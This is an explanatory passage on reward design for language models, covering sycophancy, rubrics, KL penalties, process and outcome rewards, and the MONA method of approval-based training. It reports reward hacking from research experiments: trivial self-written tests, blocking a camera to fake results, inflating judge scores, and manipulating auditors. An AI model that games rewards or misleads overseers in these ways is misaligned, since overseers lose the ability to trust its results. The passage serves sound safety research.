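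Newer work has narrowed the claim that human preferences teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of comparisons and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Agreeing with a correct claim is part of a good answer, so just counting agreeable answers overstates the bias.

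*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy using cases where the user's claim is false. A formal analysis by Shapira and Benade, summarised in EvalSafetyGap, shows that preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons. If raters reward polite correction more than agreement, training should make the model correct people more often.

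### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also write down what raters should look for. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses between answers using written principles, such as preferring the less harmful one. A reward model then learns from those choices instead of from human judgments about harm.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular task. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of the points. A rubric for a question about a painkiller might look like this:

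| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum dose | 5 |
| Warns against combining it with alcohol | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 |
| Uses headings | 1 |

The first three criteria describe what the reader needs. Headings are probably a means to clarity, and the designer would drop them if a short paragraph were easier to read. An answer that gives a dangerous dose but meets the other criteria still earns half the points. The designer can prevent this by giving no points unless the dose is correct.

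People can see how much each feature is worth in a rubric and argue about it before training, but they have to test many answers to discover that a confident tone is worth 0.62 in a reward model. However, a rubric leaves out anything its writer forgot, while raters may notice faults nobody thought to list.

A model that judges answers can also be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train such judges by rewarding the correct choice, but a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' critiques with ones written by people and found that about 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The figure reached 44 per cent for one small model.

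In one experiment, a judge received 0 for the wrong choice, 1 for the right choice, and an extra reward if the choice was right and its critique made the same main points as a person's. Judges trained this way chose correctly more often than judges rewarded for the choice alone. Rewarding the method helped because the result carried so little information. The same problem arises when developers score a model's reasoning steps.

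Copying human critiques is still a means to judging well, and it can go wrong. When Wang and colleagues scored a critique only by how many of the person's points it covered, the judge tended to game the score, so they chose a measure that also penalized points the person hadn't made.

### Prior knowledge in the training objective

Training a language model on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the objective as a loss to minimize, which is the same as maximizing:

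J(π) = E[r(y)] − β D_KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the starting policy. The *KL divergence*, D_KL, is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers that π produces. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. β scales the penalty. Christiano and colleagues used no such penalty because their agents began without a useful policy to preserve.

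The policy that maximizes J has a simple form, given in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024):

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the correct but hesitant answer, worth 1.10, in 80 per cent of attempts and the wrong but confident one, worth 1.24, in the other 20 per cent. The best policy then depends on β:

| Penalty size β | Correct answers under the best policy |
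|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% |

With no penalty, the best policy always gives the wrong answer. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit the reward model's mistake, because the starting model was more likely to give the correct answer. If the starting model had been more likely to give the wrong one, the penalty would have preserved that error instead.

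Small biases can also have large effects when β is small. If raters prefer agreement only 52 per cent of the time, the reward gap is 0.08. With β = 0.01, this gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁸, or about 3,000.

Writing out the penalty shows where the prior knowledge enters:

J(π) = E[r(y) + β log π₀(y)] − β E[log π(y)]

The term β log π₀(y) gives an answer more reward the more likely the starting model was to give it. A starting policy alone only influences where the search begins, and the agent can abandon it without losing reward, but the penalty makes resemblance to the starting policy part of what training maximizes. Suppose the starting model gives one answer almost every time and a better one once in 10,000 attempts, which is the probability AlphaGo assigned to a human playing move 37. For the trained model to give both equally often, the better answer must earn an extra reward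 of β ln 10,000, or about 9.2β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) defends the KL penalty on different grounds. It treats the starting model as a prior belief about what text should be like and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, maximizing reward pushes the model towards repeating a few high-scoring texts. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is not a good framework for this kind of training.

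If Korbak and Perez are right about the aim, the penalty is partly an end in itself. A developer who wants varied, natural writing would keep it even with a perfect reward model, while one who uses it only to limit the damage from a faulty reward model would then drop it. Because a single β serves both purposes, the developer can't loosen the protection against errors without also weakening the pull towards natural writing.

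Robotics researchers have also put prior knowledge into a learned reward in a form that preferences can correct. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a correction r′, learned from comparisons, to the designer's guess r⁰:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

For a robot arm, the guess might reward moving the hand closer to an object and the object closer to its target. Sutton and Barto object to such a reward because experience can't show it to be mistaken, but here comparisons can. In simulated tasks, robots that had a guess and learned a correction to it needed fewer comparisons than robots without a guess. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in the main tests, so its judgments were more consistent than people's would be. The correction to each step's reward had to stay between -1 and 1, which limits how far comparisons can correct a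 bad guess.

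## Rewarding correct answers or correct reasoning steps

A program can usually check the answer to a maths problem, so developers can reward a language model for solving it without asking people which solution they prefer. A program or model that checks answers is called a *verifier*. Developers can also reward each reasoning step using a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge whether a step is right.

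### Two ways to score a solution

For a solution with T steps, the two rewards are:

R_outcome = 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise

R_process = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here rₜ is the score for step t. Suppose a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? A good solution has four steps: 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 20 = 16; 16 ÷ 4 = 4; and the answer, 4. In the table, a step scores 1 if everything up to and including it is correct, and 0 otherwise.

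| Solution | Outcome reward | Sum of step scores |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps correct | 1 | 4 |
| 36 − 20 = 12, then 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct until 16 ÷ 4 = 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The same slip, after six true but useless statements | 0 | 8 |

In the second solution, the model subtracts wrongly and then divides by the number of trays instead of the size of a bag. The errors cancel, so the outcome reward reinforces both. The step scores penalize this solution, but rank it below one with a wrong answer. A plain sum also rewards padding a solution with extra steps, much as a waypoint bonus rewards going in circles. Developers can avoid this by using the average, product or lowest of the step scores, although padding still raises the average of a solution that contains a mistake.

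### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems much like the one about the baker, they trained one copy of a language model to imitate complete human-written solutions. They gave another copy only five worked examples, then repeatedly had it generate 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with the right answer. At test time, each model gave the most common answer among 96 attempts.

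The model trained on final answers got 23.5 per cent of problems wrong, and the imitator 22.3 per cent. When people checked the reasoning behind right answers, they found at least one mistake in 19.8 per cent of solutions from the model trained on final answers, compared with 11.4 per cent for the imitator. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

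The difference in reasoning is less certain than these averages suggest, because the raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9 and 4.8 per cent if both raters had to see a mistake, and 31.7 and 18.0 per cent if one was enough.

The imitator learned from demonstrations, so this comparison does not test step rewards. In another part of the study, Uesato and colleagues trained the imitator further in three ways. Two of these used judges that scored each step. One judge had learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other had learned from human labels on the steps of 1,560 solutions. At test time, a judge also helped choose among each model's 96 attempts.

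| What the further training rewarded | Wrong final answers | Mistakes in reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The right final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Scores from the judge trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Scores from the judge trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The human step labels gave no visible advantage here. The judge trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps without them, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and its own training labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

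In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a clearer result in favour of step labels. They had people mark every step of many solutions and trained a judge to predict the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this judge improved performance by about 8 per cent over one trained on final answers. But the judges only chose among solutions that another model had written. A judge that picks well from a fixed set may do worse as a reward, because training pushes the model towards solutions the judge overrates.

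Human labels are also expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists cheaper sources, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution many times from each step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This score estimates the step's value, as a value function does, and doesn't show whether the step is correct. A model may correct a mistake in a later step, so a wrong step can score well.

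### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero without rewarding individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether a maths answer matched the reference or a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

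DeepSeek also skipped the usual training on worked solutions because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model discovered. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for any of this.

DeepSeek rejected learned judges of answers and steps for these tasks because it had seen models game them in long training runs, and because retraining the judges would take more computation. It had tried step rewards early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two further reasons for abandoning them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. These reasons come from one company's experience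 rather than a controlled comparison.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of curated examples of readable reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages at four points:

| Test | R1-Zero | After curated examples | After reinforcement learning on top | Final R1 |
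|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and third columns, since both models had learned from correct answers. The model that started from curated examples was better at programming and much better at following instructions, but worse at maths and science. Even the final R1, after further training on about 800,000 examples and another round of reinforcement learning, scored lower than R1-Zero on two of the tests. These results give some support to DeepSeek's hypothesis. However, the curated examples were largely R1-Zero's own correct solutions, rewritten to be readable, so R1 did not learn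 to reason from people alone.

The third column also reflects a change in the reward. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added to the reward the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A solution with 90 out of 100 words in the right language earned an extra 0.9. DeepSeek tested this reward separately and found "a slight degradation in the model's performance". The 3.9-point gap on AIME between R1-Zero and the later model doesn't measure that degradation, because the curated examples also changed.

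DeepSeek found that a model did slightly better when it could mix languages, but kept the reward for using one language because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward therefore states an end rather than a means.

### A comparison in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared the two rewards, again on GSM8K, in a model with only half a billion parameters. Their step reward was the share of steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

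| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The step reward alone gave ten percentage points more correct answers than the outcome reward alone. This fits the usual argument for guidance, since a weak model gets few right answers to learn from but can often get some steps right.

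The reasoning did not improve in the same way. According to the abstract, the model trained on steps produced more valid reasoning, but the detailed results show the opposite. On 45 questions, 22 per cent of that model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40 per cent for the model trained on answers. The mixture with 90 per cent of the weight on steps did best, with 60 per cent valid. The solutions from the model trained on steps also differed more from the reference length than those from the model trained on answers. Forty-five questions are too few to settle the matter, but the results are a reason not to infer sound reasoning from a higher score.

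Matching a reference solution also penalizes other correct solutions. Another way to solve the baker's problem is to divide the 36 rolls into 9 bags, divide the 20 sold rolls into 5 bags, and subtract to get 4. Every step is correct, but this solution earns only half the step reward because the results 9 and 5 do not appear in the reference. The step reward has the same drawback as the bonus that hid the four-step shortcut.

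### Letting the verifier overrule the step scores

Some newer methods use step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because the verifier then gives the model nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled answer wrong on 82.9 per cent of problems in a hard collection, and still did on 78.2 per cent after one pass through the training data.

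Their method ignores the step scores whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of later steps, and compares this total with the group average. They report that average accuracy on six tests improved by about 20 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 per cent for a larger one.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained models directly on combined step scores. The step scores rose while the verifier's scores stayed flat, so the models had learned to raise the judge's scores without solving more problems. Comparing answers within a group removes any benefit from a trick that raises every total equally, but it does not clearly prevent padding, because a longer solution has more later scores to add up.

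In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use step scores on every problem but limit what a wrong answer can gain from them. In their example, a model must find the largest possible value of an expression with four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 0.75, when the right answer is about 0.81. The argument is fluent, and its steps score 0.736. The method subtracts the average score for wrong answers to the same problem, 0.643, which leaves a bonus of 0.093. A wrong answer can therefore gain only if its steps score above that average.

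Averaged over ten runs, their model solved 74.9 per cent of problems in the MATH-500 test, compared with 69.7 per cent for one trained on results alone. Both studies used fairly small models and problems with checkable answers. They show that imperfect step scores can speed up learning when a reliable verifier still checks the answers, but they provide little evidence about tasks without such a verifier.

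### Judges of steps that learn from results

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge reasoning steps without any step labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

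After training on 3,200 solutions, the judge scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. It had scored 60.3 before training, and an older model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The judge learned to check steps because doing so is a good way to predict the result. TD-Gammon similarly learned the value of a blockade without being rewarded for building one.

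Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the judge's thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the result, D, before the judge starts thinking. H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty due to the judge's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were correct. If the result starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge errs 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits) and the steps settle the result (0 bits), the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If knowing the steps leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, the bound falls to 0.03 bits. The method should therefore work less well where correct steps often lead to failure or incorrect steps to success. On tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns, the same judge improved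 only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

A learned judge can still be gamed, no matter how it was trained. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using such judges brings back this weakness, which verifiers had removed, and proposes checking steps with fixed rules where possible.

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents could game a reward that was partly based on rules. The agents built programs that make predictions from tables of data. Just over half of the reward's weight was on how well the predictions worked, and the rest was on planning and checks of the code. In two versions of the test, agents told to maximize this reward raised it by only 0.003 and 0.014, while the quality of their predictions on hidden data fell by 0.050 and 0.039. These agents were told to maximize the reward but were not trained on it. Training would search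 much longer for weaknesses, so the small gains do not show that the reward would be safe to train on.

### When step rewards preserve the best actions

A developer would like to know in advance whether a step reward can lead a model away from right answers. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. Let h be everything that has happened so far, including the model's earlier steps. Let A*_steps(h) be the set of next actions that allow the highest expected total of step rewards from then on, and A*_outcome(h) the set that allows the best expected result. Maximizing step rewards always preserves the best result if and only if:

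A*_steps(h) ⊆ A*_outcome(h) for every history h

In words, every action that is best for the step rewards must also be among the best for the outcome. Suppose a model halfway through a problem can recheck its work, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of a right answer, or carry on, which gives it 80 per cent. Three step rewards might allow these totals:

| Step reward | Recheck | Carry on | Does the condition hold? |
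|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 2.4 | Yes |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | No, because carrying on ties for best |
| C | 2.4 | 2.7 | No, because the order is reversed |

With C, a model that maximizes the step reward always carries on instead of rechecking, and loses ten percentage points of accuracy. With B, it may do either. Because the totals matter rather than the score for a single step, rechecking could score 0 as a step under A and still be the best choice if it led to better steps later. A judge given only the latest step can easily break the condition, because it may lack the earlier evidence that makes rechecking worthwhile.

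Potential-based rewards, added to the outcome reward, meet the condition by design. For example, a developer could use Math-Shepherd's estimates of the chance of success as potentials and reward the change in the estimate at each step. Adding up the estimates themselves would reward the model for taking more steps. If the estimate stays at 0.8, five steps earn 4 and ten steps earn 8.

For other step rewards, the condition is hard to check because it requires knowing the best actions after every possible history. It also describes a model that has fully learned to maximize its reward, so a step reward that breaks the condition may still help a weak model that is far from that point. This could be why Palandye and colleagues' crude matching rule worked so well.

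### Faster learning or sound reasoning

Research on step rewards often mixes two purposes. A developer may use step rewards to get right answers with less training, or may want sound reasoning for its own sake. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a tutor, whose explanation is part of what the student needs.

If a developer wants only right answers, the step reward is a means to that end, and Sutton and Barto's objection applies. The developer should compare models on final answers, as Palandye and colleagues did, and then check whether the advantage lasts when the step reward is removed. Agrawal and colleagues' method partly does this automatically, because it stops using step scores on a problem once the model starts to solve it.

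The objection doesn't apply to the tutor, because the developer would reject a model that got more answers right but gave explanations that made no sense. Sound steps are part of what the model should achieve. The same is true of a mathematical proof, where the steps are the result. A developer may also want reasoning that an overseer can check for safety.

Even then, the reward has to measure whether the reasoning is sound. Comparing the steps with a reference solution doesn't do this, because a valid alternative, like the one for the baker's rolls, would score lower. Estimating the chance of success doesn't either, because a false step can earn a reward if the model usually recovers from it. The purpose also matters. On Palandye and colleagues' figures, a developer who wanted right answers would reward only the steps, while one who wanted valid reasoning would also give a little weight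 to the answer.

The two purposes conflict only where sound reasoning reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues' condition allows a step reward to be higher for one action than another when both are equally good for the outcome. A developer can therefore reward the clearer of two equally reliable methods without losing any right answers. If the clearer method is less reliable, the developer has to decide how many right answers to give up for clarity, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

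## Safety arguments for rewarding approved actions instead of results

Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the result assumes that the designer can tell whether the agent achieved it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no mess. It can earn the same reward by sweeping the floor or by covering the lens. A more capable agent might fake its results so well that nobody would know the reward needed fixing.

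Some AI safety researchers therefore propose the opposite of the maxim. An overseer examines each action, predicts whether it is a good idea, and sets the reward before seeing the result. The overseer would approve if the robot swept and object if it covered the lens. Faking a result would then earn the robot nothing, because results no longer affect its reward.

### From approved actions to supervised processes

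Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 study of human preferences, described *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer may care about results, but only the overseer's forecast of them guides the agent.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought made a similar case for whole AI systems. One of its examples is a system that advises a business. If developers supervised outcomes, they would train the system on the company's returns, so it would learn to make decisions that look good in hindsight. If they supervised the process, they would train it to make decisions that look good to a person beforehand, and would give that person AI tools to examine each decision thoroughly.

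Ought's main safety argument is that a capable system will eventually game any measure of outcomes. Ought also points out that some outcomes, such as a vaccine's effects over several decades, arrive too late to train on. People already trust some work because of how it was done. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

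To supervise a long task this way, developers have to divide it into short ones that people can judge separately. For example, they might divide a review of the evidence on iron supplements into clarifying the question, finding studies, checking each one for bias and summarising those that pass.

Ought acknowledges that developers have a strong incentive to return to rewarding outcomes. They can almost always raise a system's final score by training all its parts together on that score, but the parts then stop having separate, understandable functions. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have already replaced more structured ones. A developer who supervises the process may therefore lose customers to one who does not.

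### What auditing single steps can prevent

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, analyses a version of the idea by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI works out its next step in a sealed environment and then prints a proposal, such as sending a particular email. People occasionally audit a proposal carefully and train the AI on their verdict, never on what happened after it acted. If an email deceived a supplier and saved the project money, the saving would not reinforce the deception.

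Byrnes agrees that rewarding approved actions instead of results removes one danger. An AI trained on results may gradually learn to acquire money, influence or computing power, because these help with almost any task. Training on audits does not reinforce such actions for their effects. But it trains the AI to impress the auditors, and Byrnes expects its explanations to turn into manipulation, or even disinformation where the auditors can't check them.

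He also thinks a capable AI could still come to care about the future. Auditors judge a step partly by its likely consequences, so an AI that predicts their verdicts needs to predict consequences too. It might develop preferences about those consequences, and training would not remove them as long as they led to steps the auditors liked. In a new situation, the AI might act on these preferences before anyone could correct it.

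Byrnes has equally serious doubts about capability. An AI trained this way chooses its next step by how it would look in an audit, not by whether it helps the project succeed. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and could ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper steel. The question may be important, but an auditor who has not followed the design can't tell. For the AI to ask it, the auditor must rate it above thousands of similar-looking but useless questions, rather than merely accept it as reasonable, because the AI has no other reason to choose it.

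An auditor might have to redo much of the project to make that judgment. Byrnes therefore expects this kind of training to make advanced AI far less capable, though it may not have held back the systems that existed when he wrote. He doubts that an advanced AI trained this way could get anything significant done, but says he may have missed good counterarguments.

### How MONA changes the objective

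At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximize the expected return, E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]. Under MONA, it maximizes only two rewards for the present action:

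r_immediate(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can therefore learn to take actions that bring benefits much later, as long as the overseer can see why they would.

The overseer's approval estimates how useful an action will be later, as a value function does, but results never correct that estimate. MONA deliberately leaves out this correction because training on results can fix an overseer's honest mistakes but can also teach the agent to fake good results. An overseer who wrongly believes a locked door is open will therefore keep approving steps towards it.

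Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to evaluate that action during training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's action affects later states and their rewards, and all those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count, and later states affect neither. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the immediate state and those two rewards, but nothing after them. It gains nothing by disabling a camera now to collect a faked reward later, though it can still gain by misleading the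 overseer about its present action.

The theorem covers only incentives that come from the reward. In 2020, Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his concern that a model may learn to pursue its own aims while it works. Training on single steps can produce longer plans. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for gaming over several steps but does not guarantee that a model won't do it.

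### The test-writing experiment

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote code and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length.

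Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 for writing either varied or trivial tests, and its code then passes 70 per cent of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.8 with varied tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA uses only the first reward to train the choice of tests, and since that is 0.1 for both kinds, it doesn't favour trivial ones.

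The agents with ordinary training earned more reward overall than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on high-quality tests they had not seen. After about 500 training steps, one agent with ordinary training had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. On the same task, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

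The approval reward ignored coverage, so it gave the MONA agents no direct reason to write varied tests. They probably wrote them because the model already did so before training, while ordinary training gave the other agents a reason to stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA removes a bad incentive than that approval teaches good methods. The setting was also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believed this instruction affected what it learned.

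### The camera experiment

The second experiment used longer sequences of actions on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and the attempt ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. The intended solution would earn 0.94 if it took 6 steps, while blocking the camera would earn 1.84 if it took 16.

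To set the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for a different reward that penalized the second box. They then used that policy's value function as the overseer's forecast. On average across ten neural-network runs of each method, agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box, while agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera.

An agent can also avoid a trick only because it never finds it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent learned to stop blocking it, and its behaviour was similar in all three runs.

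The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent optimized. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval reward contained random errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even when the errors were large, with some horizons they still performed well without gaming the reward.

This experiment is limited because the overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, an unusual advantage for an overseer. Mataric's robot experiment had the same limitation.

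MONA also did better in a third experiment, on simulated loan applications, where ordinary training produced decisions that depended on information the model was supposed to ignore, and MONA did not.

### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer who is unsure about an action might want to see its result before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task after the agent's first step, and the result determined the approval for that step. Gaming over several steps returned because the agent, though it could no longer benefit from its own later actions, could still take a first step that led the frozen copy to a high score. In the programming task, this kind of approval would again favour trivial tests, because the frozen copy's code would pass them more easily.

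They list six ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer sets approval | Gaming it can still reward |
|---|---|
| Forecasts whether the action would help the overseer complete the task | Actions that mislead the overseer |
| Forecasts whether the action will be useful if the agent continues | Actions that only look useful |
| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Tricks the forecaster expects to score well |
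| Completes the task in a simulator and uses the score | Tricks the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

Results can influence approval indirectly, for example through a prediction market. Traders who bet on the agent's final score will back an action that sets up a faked score, and the overseer may approve the action without understanding why its price is high.

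Further down the list, the agent can use more strategies that the overseer does not understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues left it to later research to find the best compromise in realistic tasks.

### A reproduction with learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the camera task and replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. One simple model predicted the probability that an action was part of an attempt with the intended behaviour, and another did the same for attempts with gaming. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second.

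| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns confirm the original contrast, but Heath calculated them from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, not from a new full-length training run. The last column shows the best of Heath's short pilot runs with learned approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once.

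The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into the hole has little chance to learn the trick. Heath also makes this point, and says longer training might produce either better performance or more gaming. The learned approval also depends on examples labelled as gaming. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise gaming, and such an overseer could not supply those labels reliably.

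### What an approved agent cannot learn

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward equals the true value of the next state under an optimal policy, the agent learns an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. But both results assume perfect optimization, and an overseer who could give approval based on the optimal policy would already know how valuable every action was.

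The shortcut from the earlier examples shows how an overseer's limited knowledge can limit the agent. Suppose the overseer knows a six-step route worth 0.774 but not the four-step shortcut worth 0.857. It thinks the shortcut's first step leads to a dead end, so the agent would have to step back and take the usual route, for a total of eight steps worth 0.95⁷, or about 0.698. The agent therefore takes the six-step route. Even if it tried the shortcut by accident and succeeded, the approval for that first step would not rise.

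However, people can often judge a plan they could not have invented. If the overseer looks at the cell after the first step and sees that the goal is three steps away, approval for the shortcut rises to 0.857 and the agent takes it. This partly answers Byrnes, who doubted that an auditor could pick out the useful steps. The strength of the answer depends on how much easier it is for the overseer to check a step than to think of it, which neither experiment measured with human overseers.

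Farquhar and colleagues say a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised human experts. Byrnes makes the same objection. Excluding such moves would have no benefit in Go. In a task with a poor measure of success, however, MONA also excludes tricks that the overseer may be unable to tell from brilliant moves.

MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. Developers can divide a task into smaller steps, but each step has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this requirement could severely restrict AI systems far more capable than people.

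They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most gaming. They advised better monitoring first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the danger of gaming over many steps less hypothetical, but it does not show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

Their advice is compatible with Prendergast's argument for paying by output, which also requires a measure that is hard to distort. When the overseer knows little and the result is easy to fake, neither rewarding approved actions nor rewarding results is reliable.

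### Keeping visible reasoning out of the reward

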